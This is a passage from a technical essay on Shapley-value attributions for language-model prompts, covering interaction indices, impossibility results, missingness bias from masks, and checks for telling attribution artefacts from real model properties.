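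Like an average, the Shapley value loses information but is still a reasonable summary, in this case of many masked prompts. That does not justify using it to predict the effect of one edit, which an analyst can measure directly. Removing each of twenty tokens in turn takes 21 runs with forced decoding, including one for the full prompt, and the analyst can report the results next to the Shapley values.

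### What interaction indices add

An interaction index also assigns numbers to groups of tokens. For two tokens, it is v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none), the effect of the pair beyond the separate effects of its members. This is 1 if the model needs both tokens, −1 if either suffices and 0 if each adds half, so it separates the three rules. In a longer prompt, the Shapley interaction index averages the same difference over the coalitions that contain neither token:

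$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr)$$

This index is also an average, so it has the same weakness as the Shapley value, but for larger groups. Suppose the model scores 1 when three tokens are all present and 0 otherwise. Any two of them interact fully when the third is present and not at all when it is absent, so each pair's index is 1/2. The three indices add up to 1.5, which is more than the total score. One common way to restore the total is to subtract half of each pair's index from each member's attribution. Each token's attribution then falls from 1/3 to −1/6, even though no token ever lowers the score.

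The coefficients of the unanimity games avoid this problem. In the same example, the group of three gets 1 and every smaller group gets 0, which describes the rule exactly. But the full list of coefficients is as long as the list of scores it is meant to explain. Stopping at pairs still leaves 190 interactions and 20 single-token values for twenty tokens. Effects that need three or more tokens also no longer appear as separate terms. Interactions are also more sensitive to noise in the scores.

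For a short phrase like "not good", the extra number is well worth having because the pair's −3 measures how strongly the combination counts against a favourable verdict. The two Shapley values each include half of that effect, so it can't be seen from them alone.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem (PNAS, 2024) concerns using attributions to infer how a model responds to changes in one feature. A user must decide, from the attributions alone, which of two possible behaviours the model has near the current input, for example whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases.

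The user's rule for deciding has two success rates: how often it recognises a rising model and how often it recognises a falling one. Each is the rate for the model with that behaviour on which the rule does worst. By the theorem, the two rates add up to at most 1. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rising" scores 1 and 0, so no rule based on the attributions has a better guarantee than one that ignores them. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by doing no better than random guessing.

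The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the output minus its average over the baseline. Linear here means that, if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires continuous features and a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as classes of neural networks usually are.

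An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, so completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model returns z for an input z, and a second returns 3z up to z = 0.5 and 2 − z after that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

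Bilodeau and colleagues found that attributions can mislead even in models that weren't chosen as worst cases. In a simple family of one-feature models with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's response in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to infer which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

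These experiments used pixels and table columns, so they don't show how often Shapley values mislead people about text. Tokens are also not continuous, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete features with more than a few values. The closest equivalent of their question for text is what would happen if a third word replaced the original. If the baseline for "not" is "quite", no coalition contains "hardly", so we can't infer the effect of replacing "not" with "hardly" from the attribution of "not" without further assumptions about the model.

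Several methods still work despite the theorem. Complete and linear methods recover the model's behaviour exactly if the model is known to be linear. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also always change the input and run the model again, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend as a starting point. They estimate that checking ten continuous features takes about 20,000 runs in the worst case, but comparing "not" with "hardly" in one prompt takes only two.

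*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Its proof relies on there being many good models that rank the correlated features differently. This is a problem for drawing conclusions about the data, but not for explaining one fixed model.

### Attention and additive explanations

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, object to the form of the explanation. A list of attributions looks like an additive model, which gives each token a weight and adds the weights to get the output. They prove that a transformer, the attention-based network behind most language models, can't represent such a model unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

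The proof uses a text that repeats one word, such as "perfect". In an additive model, each repetition adds to the score. Attention takes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the output doesn't change with the number of repetitions. This holds for any number of layers and for both decoders and models like BERT.

The proof leaves out position information, which real models have and could in principle use to count repeated words. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't do this for every text. They also trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with position information, on artificial texts where every word had a fixed weight. When a text only repeated the word "perfect", the trained models' outputs hardly changed with its length. Two-layer networks without attention learned the additive rule fairly well.

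Leemann and colleagues then computed Shapley values for these repeated texts. The true weight of "perfect" was 1.5, but its attributions were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. The efficiency and symmetry axioms explain this pattern. If the score is always about 6 above that of the empty text, and the copies have roughly equal effects, each copy gets about 3 in a text of two words and 0.5 in a text of twelve. These values don't match the rule that generated the data, but they fairly describe the trained model, which didn't learn that rule.

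The Shapley value exists for every game, including the one where the model needs both tokens, so it does not assume that the model is additive. It summarises the scores without predicting each of them. KernelSHAP fits an additive function, but only to calculate the Shapley value. It is a mistake to subtract a token's attribution from the full score to predict the score without that token. Leemann and colleagues point out that people often read attributions this way, and their objection to that reading is sound.

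Their alternative, SLALOM (the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), gives each token two numbers. The value u is the log-odds that the token produces on its own, and the importance s determines its weight among other tokens:

$$F=\sum_i\alpha_i u_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose "excellent" has a value of 4, "the" has a value of 1, and "excellent" gets nine times as much weight. Together they score 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. Removing "the" raises the score to 4. If the empty text scores 0, the Shapley values are 3.35 for "excellent" and 0.35 for "the", so "the" gets a positive attribution even though the text scores higher without it. The SLALOM values and weights show why, since "the" is mildly favourable alone but lowers the weighted average when it appears with "excellent".

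On sentiment classifiers, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in output. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method. In a test that used only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM and SHAP did equally well on average, and SHAP did slightly better on GPT-2, the only decoder in that comparison. So the second number seems to help mainly with predicting the size of an effect. But SLALOM gives each token one fixed value and a positive weight, so it can't represent the running example, where "not good" scores lower than either word alone.

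### Irrelevant features with large attributions

A group of researchers who use formal logic to explain models has argued since 2023 that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features that are each 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on whether the second is 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature guarantees the output and the second is irrelevant. Averaging over all values of the absent features gives:

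| Features present | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature adds 0.25 when it joins first and subtracts 0.25 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. The irrelevant feature gets 0.25.

Such cases are not rare among small functions. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, at least one input had an irrelevant feature that outranked a relevant one. Each function has sixteen inputs, and the paper's counts imply that this happened for only about 10% of all inputs across these functions. An irrelevant feature ranked first for about 0.16% of them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to functions with more features.

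One reply is that a feature that is irrelevant in this sense need not be a null player. In the example, knowing that the second feature is 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the feature stops mattering only once the first is known. Relevance is about what guarantees the prediction, while the Shapley value measures average changes in the output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply because the most important feature for a prediction can get zero while a useless one gets the largest value. That is a good reason not to read a Shapley value as a guarantee, but it depends on equating importance with guaranteeing the prediction.

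Létoffé and colleagues now attribute the problem to the value function rather than Shapley's rule, and propose a value function based on their logical definition. A simple function of this kind assigns a coalition 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the first feature then receives an attribution of 1 and the second receives 0.

This works well for small models but would probably be of little use for prompts. If absent words can be replaced with anything, the replacements can include an instruction to give a different answer, so hardly any part of a prompt guarantees the response. When only the complete prompt guarantees it, each of the n tokens gets 1/n, and the attributions don't distinguish between them. Restricting the replacements would help, but then the analyst has to choose which to allow, as with any other definition of absence.

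### Correct sums and useful rankings

If efficiency were a good sign that an attribution describes the model, attributions with sums closer to the correct value should also do better in tests of the model's behaviour. Nguyen checked this for Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, where the sums were often far off. The tests deleted or inserted the highest-ranked tokens first and measured the change in score.

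Despite the incorrect sums, the rankings beat random ones for 91% of output tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. Rankings with smaller errors in the sum tended to have a slightly larger advantage over random ones, but the error predicted that advantage poorly, with correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion.

Nguyen also notes that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only complete methods, so it doesn't apply to a method whose attributions sum incorrectly. Such a method may still be unreliable.

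The experiment tested one method, which approximates its sums badly, so the correlations it found don't apply to Shapley values. The sum of Shapley values is even less informative, because standard methods such as KernelSHAP produce the correct sum by construction.

### What monotonicity guarantees

The case for the Shapley value is stronger when an axiom describes behaviour that users can recognise. Chen and Guo (2026) look for such axioms in *Shapley in Context*, which focuses on finance, where regulators expect banks to be able to explain their models. They use Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent phrases with fixed text. One of their axioms says that a phrase cannot have a negative attribution if the text never scores lower with the phrase than with its replacement, whatever the rest of the text is.

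Baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom because it averages marginal contributions. Each contribution compares the phrase with its replacement in some mixture of the original and baseline texts. If none of these comparisons is negative, their average cannot be negative.

Chen and Guo illustrate this with FinBERT, a version of BERT that classifies financial text as positive, neutral or negative. Their score is the probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". In the original text, a company reported strong earnings for this quarter, and the score is about 0.94. In the baseline, it reported a financial statement for this year, and the score is about −0.04. "Strong", which the baseline omits, gets an attribution of 0.95, "earnings" gets 0.05 and "for this quarter" gets −0.02. These attributions match what most readers would expect. Because the baseline phrases fit the sentence, the mixed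 texts are also close to ordinary English.

The guarantee also gives some information about the model. If "strong" had a negative attribution, at least one of the mixed texts must score lower with "strong" than without it. An average can't exceed its largest term, so an attribution of 0.95 proves that "strong" raised the score by at least 0.95 in some mixed text. It doesn't show which one, or that "strong" raised the score in all of them, just as the positive attribution of "good" didn't mean that it helped in "not good".

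The condition is also hard to meet in full. For example, "strong" is favourable before "earnings" but probably not before "decline". The proof needs the condition to hold only for the mixed texts, but checking them all requires the same scores as the exact Shapley value, and an analyst who has those scores could look at them directly. The axiom also does not single out the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value and the effect of replacing one phrase in the full text satisfy it too, because both average the same kind of comparisons with nonnegative weights.

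Chen and Guo argue that a method which behaves correctly in clear cases deserves more trust in complicated ones. This is reasonable as a minimum requirement, since a method that gave "strong" a negative attribution here would be hard to defend. But correct behavior in clear cases is weaker evidence about texts with negation or irony, where a word's effect changes direction and the axiom no longer applies. The theorem holds for any score, including the log-probability of a decoder's answer, but FinBERT is a classifier, so the example doesn't show how often a decoder would meet the theorem's condition.

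## How to tell an artefact from a property of the model

A Shapley attribution can satisfy every axiom and still mostly describe how the model reacts to mask tokens. To test for this, an analyst can change a choice that is irrelevant to the question and check whether the finding still holds. If it doesn't, the finding is an artefact of that choice.

An attribution is an artefact if it depends on a choice that is irrelevant to the question being asked. Someone who asks how the verdict on "not good" would change if the reviewer had written "quite good" has chosen "quite" as the replacement for "not", so a different result with "very" is not an artefact. Someone who asks only which of the two words made the verdict unfavourable has no reason to prefer one of Llama 3's reserved tokens to another as a mask, so an answer that depends on which one the software uses is an artefact.

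Whether a finding passes the test also depends on how the analyst states it. In the first section, raising the score of "not" alone from −0.5 to 1 changed the attribution of "not" from −2 to −1.25 and that of "good" from 0.5 to −0.25. The claim that "good" counted in the film's favour therefore fails the test, but the claim that "not" counted against it passes. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because all the masks an analyst tries could disturb the model in the same way.

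### Comparing two masks

Let v and v′ be the value functions for two masks, with the same prompt, players and score, and let d(S) = v′(S) − v(S). By linearity,

$$\phi_i(v')-\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(v'-v)=\phi_i(d)$$

The change in each attribution is therefore the Shapley value of a third game, whose scores are the differences between the two masks' scores. In the example above, the difference d is 1.5 for "not" alone and 0 for the other coalitions. This game's Shapley values are 0.75 for "not" and −0.75 for "good", which equal the changes in the attributions.

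Let d(S) be the change in the model's score when we switch masks, with only the inputs in S left unmasked. The change in input i's attribution is the Shapley value of d for i, which is an average of terms of the form d(S with i) − d(S). So if switching masks changes no score by more than 0.1, it can't change any attribution by more than 0.2. The full prompt contains no masks, so d(all) = 0 and the changes in the attributions always sum to −d(none).

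Whether the order of two tokens can change depends on the difference between their Shapley values:

$$\phi_i(d)-\phi_j(d)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl(d(S\cup\{i\})-d(S\cup\{j\})\bigr)$$

Every term compares two coalitions of the same size. If the bias depends only on how many tokens are missing, all these terms are zero and every token's attribution shifts by the same amount.

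Suppose three tokens have attributions of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and a second mask lowers the score of the fully masked prompt by 0.6. The total divided among the tokens rises by 0.6, so each token gets 0.2 more and the attributions become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The third token's attribution changes sign, but the order of the tokens stays the same. If the second mask also shifts the scores with one or two tokens masked, those shifts cancel out, however large they are, as long as they depend only on the number of tokens masked.

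Now suppose the second mask lowers the score by 0.6 whenever the third token is missing. The third token's attribution rises by the full 0.6, so the attributions become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, and the third token now ranks first. Only a bias that depends on which tokens are missing can change the ranking in this way. An end-of-text marker that makes the model ignore everything before it causes this kind of bias, because the marker's position determines which words the model ignores.

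Rankings by absolute size are less robust. If the attributions are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, adding 0.2 to each gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The third token falls from second place to last. Keeping the signs when comparing the order of tokens across masks avoids this problem.

### Measuring and correcting missingness bias

The problem can be serious in image classifiers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a model that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the model's answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

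They use a measure of missingness bias that Jain and colleagues introduced in 2022. It compares how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs with how often it does so on the original inputs:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here p is the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q is the share of masked inputs it assigns to c. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares, so it is zero when they are equal. If the model splits the original inputs evenly between two classes and the masked inputs 80 to 20, the bias is about 0.19.

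The measure can miss large errors. If masking flips every prediction in that evenly split set, the shares stay at 50% and the measured bias is zero. It can also count correct behaviour as bias. A model should perhaps predict "healthy" more often when the mask hides all evidence of a tumour, and a default answer may be reasonable when the mask hides most of a question. The measure is most useful when the masked parts are known to be irrelevant, as in the brain scan.

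Sridhar and colleagues then correct the bias without changing the model. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z for the possible answers with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the original input as closely as possible. Because the bias grows with the share of masked features, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate.

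In tests on medical images, tables and exam questions, using a separate correction for each masking rate often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model on masked inputs. It also improved accuracy on masked inputs. The advantage seems to come partly from keeping the corrections separate, since a single correction for all masking rates usually did worse than retraining. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the model's outputs.

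The difference game shows how such a correction can change Shapley values. With two possible answers and log-odds as the score, adding a constant for each masking rate shifts every attribution equally, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. MCal can change the ranking, because W can also rescale the logits by different amounts at different masking rates. But its correction depends only on the logits and the masking rate, so two coalitions of the same size with the same logits get the same correction, even if the mask distorted one score and left the other accurate.

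MCal's training target is also questionable for this purpose, because MCal learns to bring predictions back towards the original answers, even when an answer should change because the word behind it is missing. It can't restore each answer individually, but it may remove some real effects of the missing words along with the bias.

For language, Sridhar and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, but only to choose among fixed answers to medical exam questions. They replaced missing words with the string "UNKWORDS". With four answers, MCal has 20 numbers to fit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full matrix would have about 2.5 billion. They warn of overfitting when there are many classes. If W could only rescale each logit, the total would fall to 100,000. Their experiments do not show whether the correction would work for freely generated text.

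### Replacement words with their own meaning

Using ordinary words as replacements avoids strange mask tokens, but these words also affect the model's output. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of a film review, "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labels negative. One coalition contains "is fun but", and the software fills the other two places with "practice" and "brief". The classifier gives "practice is fun but brief" a 51% probability of being negative. Restoring the original word "plot" produces "plot is fun but brief", and the probability falls to 3%.

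"Plot" therefore gets a contribution of −0.48 in this coalition, although a reference ranking places it second among the words that support the negative verdict. Lu attributes such errors to replacements that push the prediction in one direction. The −0.48 correctly compares "plot" with "practice", but that isn't the comparison the user wanted. Averaging over many replacements reduces the effect of each one, so the problem is worst when the software draws only a few.

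Lu proposes giving more weight to replacement words that are uninformative on their own. The weight is 1 if the classifier, given only the replacement word, assigns equal probability to every label, and 0 if it assigns all the probability to one label. The algorithm multiplies the score without the original word by this weight, then subtracts the result from the score with the word.

Weighting the replacements creates a new artefact because the algorithm never divides by the total weight. Suppose a word has no effect, so the score is 0.8 with or without it, and its replacement has a weight of 0.5. The word gets 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 instead of 0. The result violates the null-player axiom and is no longer a Shapley value.

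Lu nevertheless reports that the weights improved results for BERT on all five classification datasets. Without the weights, random replacements did better than plausible ones on three of the five, which suggests that natural-looking text alone doesn't guarantee a better attribution. The tests replaced the highest-ranked words with padding tokens, and deleting the words gave similar results. These tests are useful evidence about the rankings because they used different masks from the attributions. However, the experiments covered only BERT and RoBERTa, both masked language models, so they don't show how well the weights would work for a model that generates text.

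Asking people which words matter may not settle whether an attribution is an artefact, because a person who knows why a review is negative may not know why the model classifies it that way. On a sentiment dataset, Lu found rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.23 between a researcher's word rankings and the four sets of attributions, but the researcher's rankings did no better than the attributions in the tests with padding.

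### The token noise study

Some studies report that much of a model's answer depends on "token noise", meaning tokens that don't change the choice on offer. Mohammadi made this argument in *Wait, It's All Token Noise?* (2024) and has since rewritten the study with newer models. In the flight example from an earlier section, the two prices and two travel times together received only 11.2% of the credit for the answer given by Muse Glimmer, an open model by Meta.

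Changing an intact prompt and masking words in it provide different kinds of evidence. Changing the prompt can show a real sensitivity in the model, because someone could send either version. Masking shows how the model responds when the words are missing, which may or may not predict how it responds to other wordings.

Mohammadi gives two invented models that separate these effects. Each has one player for a price and one for the surrounding words, and the total to explain is measured from a prompt with both masked. The effect sizes in the table are examples.

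| | Credit for the price | Credit for the wording | Effect of an equivalent wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the wording has no effect, but a synonym adds 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Masking the wording gives a score of −4, but a synonym has no effect | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the attributions don't reflect the model's large sensitivity to wording. In the second, the price gets only 10% of the credit, although the model responds the same way to both wordings. The share of credit that goes to the wording therefore doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to rewording.

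The real models did respond to changes in intact prompts. Adding four invisible zero-width spaces raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding five blank lines lowered the probability for Google's Gemma 4 12B from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi chose these cases to show that such changes can happen, but the sensitivity also appeared in other cases. In tests with four different numbers of extra line breaks, at least one number changed the score on every one of the sixteen flight questions for three of the four models.

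Mohammadi also computed Shapley values without masking anything. The players were ten edits, such as changing "Flight" to "Option" or a comma to a semicolon, plus a $150 change in one price. When a player is absent, the original text stays in place, so every coalition is a complete question. Eleven players give only 2,048 versions, few enough to score them all.

Ignoring signs, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the flight questions for Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B. For the two Gemma models, the price change outweighed the edits on three quarters of the questions. A single edit usually mattered much less than the price. In Muse Glimmer, the median size of the price attribution was 1.51, compared with 0.33 for the most influential edit. This is good evidence that the sensitivity to presentation is real, though mostly smaller than the 11.2% might suggest.

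The masked and unmasked calculations hardly agreed on which words matter. For each edit, Mohammadi compared the size of its attribution with the total credit the masked calculation assigned to the words it changed. The median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27, depending on the model. Both calculations could be right, since masking "Flight" and changing it to "Option" are different interventions. But someone who wants to know which words to rephrase would learn little from the masked attributions.

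The low credit for prices and travel times also doesn't mean that they had no effect on the models' choices. In ten questions, one flight was better on either price or travel time and no worse on the other. All four models gave the better flight a probability above 0.9 every time.

Part of the explanation is that the Shapley value averages over prompts with most of their words missing, where a price on its own means little. The table shows Muse Glimmer's scores for one flight question, in log-odds of choosing flight A. The last two columns show the effect of adding a word to a fully masked prompt and to a prompt missing only that word.

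| Word | Shapley value | Added first | Added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (price of A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "$350" (price of B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

In the complete prompt, the price of B clearly favours A, as expected, yet its Shapley value is close to zero. The "B." has its largest effect when everything else is missing. The model may simply be copying the only answer letter in the prompt, and the effect would then be little evidence of how it compares flights. The −2.00 is harder to dismiss, but removing "B." also leaves an instruction that offers only "A" as an answer.

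The share of the prices and travel times in Qwen 3.8 27B stays low when the mask changes, as an earlier section described, but individual attributions are less stable. When Mohammadi replaced the underscores used as masks with empty strings or random tokens, only 71–75% of the attributions kept their sign, and their median rank correlation with the original ones was 0.58 to 0.67. Some of the sign changes probably come from values near zero, but a claim about the direction of one word's influence would still need more support than one set of masked prompts can give.

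The median share of credit given to the prices and travel times depends on how words are grouped. It rises from 19.1% with separate words as players to 40.8% with ten phrases as players, and to 64.7% when all words except the four values form a single player. The claim that prices and travel times received a minority of the credit therefore holds for separate words but not for the coarsest grouping, so it is an artefact by the test above if the question doesn't imply a particular grouping.

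### Testing an attribution with its own mask

Researchers often check an attribution by masking the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the score falls. If they use the same mask that produced the attribution, an artefact of that mask can pass the check.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens with additive effects on the model's score. Token 1 adds 1. Replacing token 2 with another word has no effect, but masking it disrupts the model's processing and lowers the score by 3. The Shapley values are therefore 1 and 3. A test that masks the highest-ranked token first would mask token 2, the score would fall by 3, and the ranking would appear correct. A ranking with token 1 first would do worse on this test, although token 1 is the only one whose meaning affects the score.

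A low score in such a test, where masking the top tokens hardly changes the model's output, shows that the ranking is a poor guide even to the effects of the mask used to compute it. A high score shows only that the ranking predicts those effects.

The evaluation of MCal has a related weakness. Sridhar and colleagues computed SHAP attributions for a brain-scan model with and without the correction, kept only the top-ranked parts of each scan, and measured how much confidence the model lost in its original prediction. The corrected model lost less, which they interpreted as a sign of better explanations. But MCal trains the model's outputs to stay close to the original prediction under masking, so the loss could shrink even if the rankings were no better. A model that always kept its original prediction would lose no confidence with any ranking.

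The opposite test removes the top-ranked features and measures the loss of confidence. Lu counts a large loss as evidence of a good ranking, while Sridhar and colleagues count a small loss as evidence of a robust model. Both readings make sense, but the loss depends on both the quality of the ranking and the model's response to masks, so a single number can't separate them. To compare rankings, the analyst should keep the model and the test mask fixed and change only the ranking.

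The check is more informative when the test uses a different mask. In the example with two tokens, replacing token 2 with ordinary words would show that the ranking is wrong. But the new mask needs to have different weaknesses. Two reserved tokens may distort a model's output in the same way, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a reserved token and a natural rewording.

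### Masks that the model met in training

A stricter rule would accept only the kinds of missing input that the model learned to handle in training. BERT's mask token partly meets this condition, but most decoders have no equivalent, so their developers would have to add masked text to the training data.

The masking used in training must also match the coalitions in the Shapley formula. When Sridhar and colleagues retrained models for comparison, they masked each feature with a probability of one half. For a prompt of twenty tokens, this would leave five or fewer visible in only about 2% of training examples. But the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so 30% of the weight in each token's attribution falls on cases where it joins a coalition of five or fewer. The model would get little training on inputs that strongly affect the result. A better match would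 be to pick the number of tokens to mask first, with every number equally likely, and then pick that many tokens at random.

A model trained to answer correctly with words masked learns to guess from the remaining words, so a missing word is still not a neutral input. The model's scores approximate the conditional value function, which can credit a repeated fact that the original model ignored. Retraining therefore helps most when developers do it before release, because the model being studied is then the one people use.

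The rule would exclude most current attributions for decoders. It may be too strict, since an unfamiliar mask can still give accurate scores for some prompts. But models can behave differently on synthetic inputs than on ordinary ones, so it is reasonable to expect an analyst who uses an unfamiliar mask to have some evidence that the difference doesn't affect the finding.

### Checks for an attribution

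An analyst can apply the following checks in order. The early ones measure noise that would otherwise confuse the later comparisons.

1. **Repeat the calculation with new random seeds.** This shows how much comes from the random choice of coalitions and, if the model writes new answers, from the sampling that *llmSHAP* (2025) is concerned with. With ten phrases as players, Mohammadi found a largest error of 0.21 log-odds after 100 random orders and 0.071 after 1,000, so a smaller attribution could have the wrong sign. Reading probabilities directly doesn't remove all noise either. For Qwen, running a prompt alongside different prompts changed its log-odds by up to 0.25. Stable results across seeds rule out sampling noise as the cause of a finding, but say nothing about bias from the mask.

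2. **Change the mask.** The analyst should keep the prompt, score and players fixed and, if possible, use the same coalitions, so that the difference game isolates the effect of the mask. It is best to try masks that work differently, such as a reserved token, deletion and blocked attention. A change larger than the noise from the first check shows that the finding depends on the mask. Agreement rules out a peculiarity of one mask, but not a problem that all of them share.

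3. **Regroup the tokens.** Joining word fragments is a good start, followed by phrases or sentences. If a conclusion survives, the tokeniser and the exact division into players probably didn't cause it. If it changes, the mask may still be fine, because larger players divide joint effects differently. The analyst then has to decide which grouping fits the question.

4. **Inspect the empty coalition and some mid-sized ones.** The score of the fully masked prompt sets the total to divide, so a strong preference there affects every attribution. Some masked prompts should also be read in full. When the score compares two answers, the analyst should check that the model still gives them a reasonable share of the probability. Even on one complete prompt, Gemma 4 12B gave "A" and "B" together only about 5%, so their log-odds described answers it would rarely have chosen freely. Plotting the difference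 between two masks against the number of missing tokens shows whether the bias depends mainly on size, in which case the signed order is fairly safe. This check can find suspicious scores, but a normal-looking score may still be wrong.

5. **Insert a token that should not matter.** An extra line break can serve as a new player. If it gets a large attribution but has almost no effect on the complete prompt, its credit comes from heavily masked prompts. If both effects are large, the model really is sensitive to it, as the zero-width spaces show. A small attribution is reassuring only about that token in that position. Masking a noun in the middle of a sentence may disturb the model much more than removing a line break.

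6. **Compare with natural edits.** The analyst can replace a word with realistic alternatives, or remove it and repair the sentence, then score the complete prompts. Each comparison takes only two runs with forced decoding, compared with about 50,000 for Mohammadi's masked calculation on one flight question. If an attribution says that a word matters and no sensible edit changes the answer, the attribution should not guide how someone rewrites the prompt. The word may still matter jointly with another one that carries the same information, so it is worth editing such words together.

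Natural edits also need testing in several wordings. Mohammadi added "only" before the cheaper price in 1,024 versions of one flight question, all with the same flights and prices. In Muse Glimmer, adding the word made the cheaper flight more likely in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and had no effect in 248. In the original wording, it raised the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, so a researcher who tested only that version would have found a clear effect in the expected direction.
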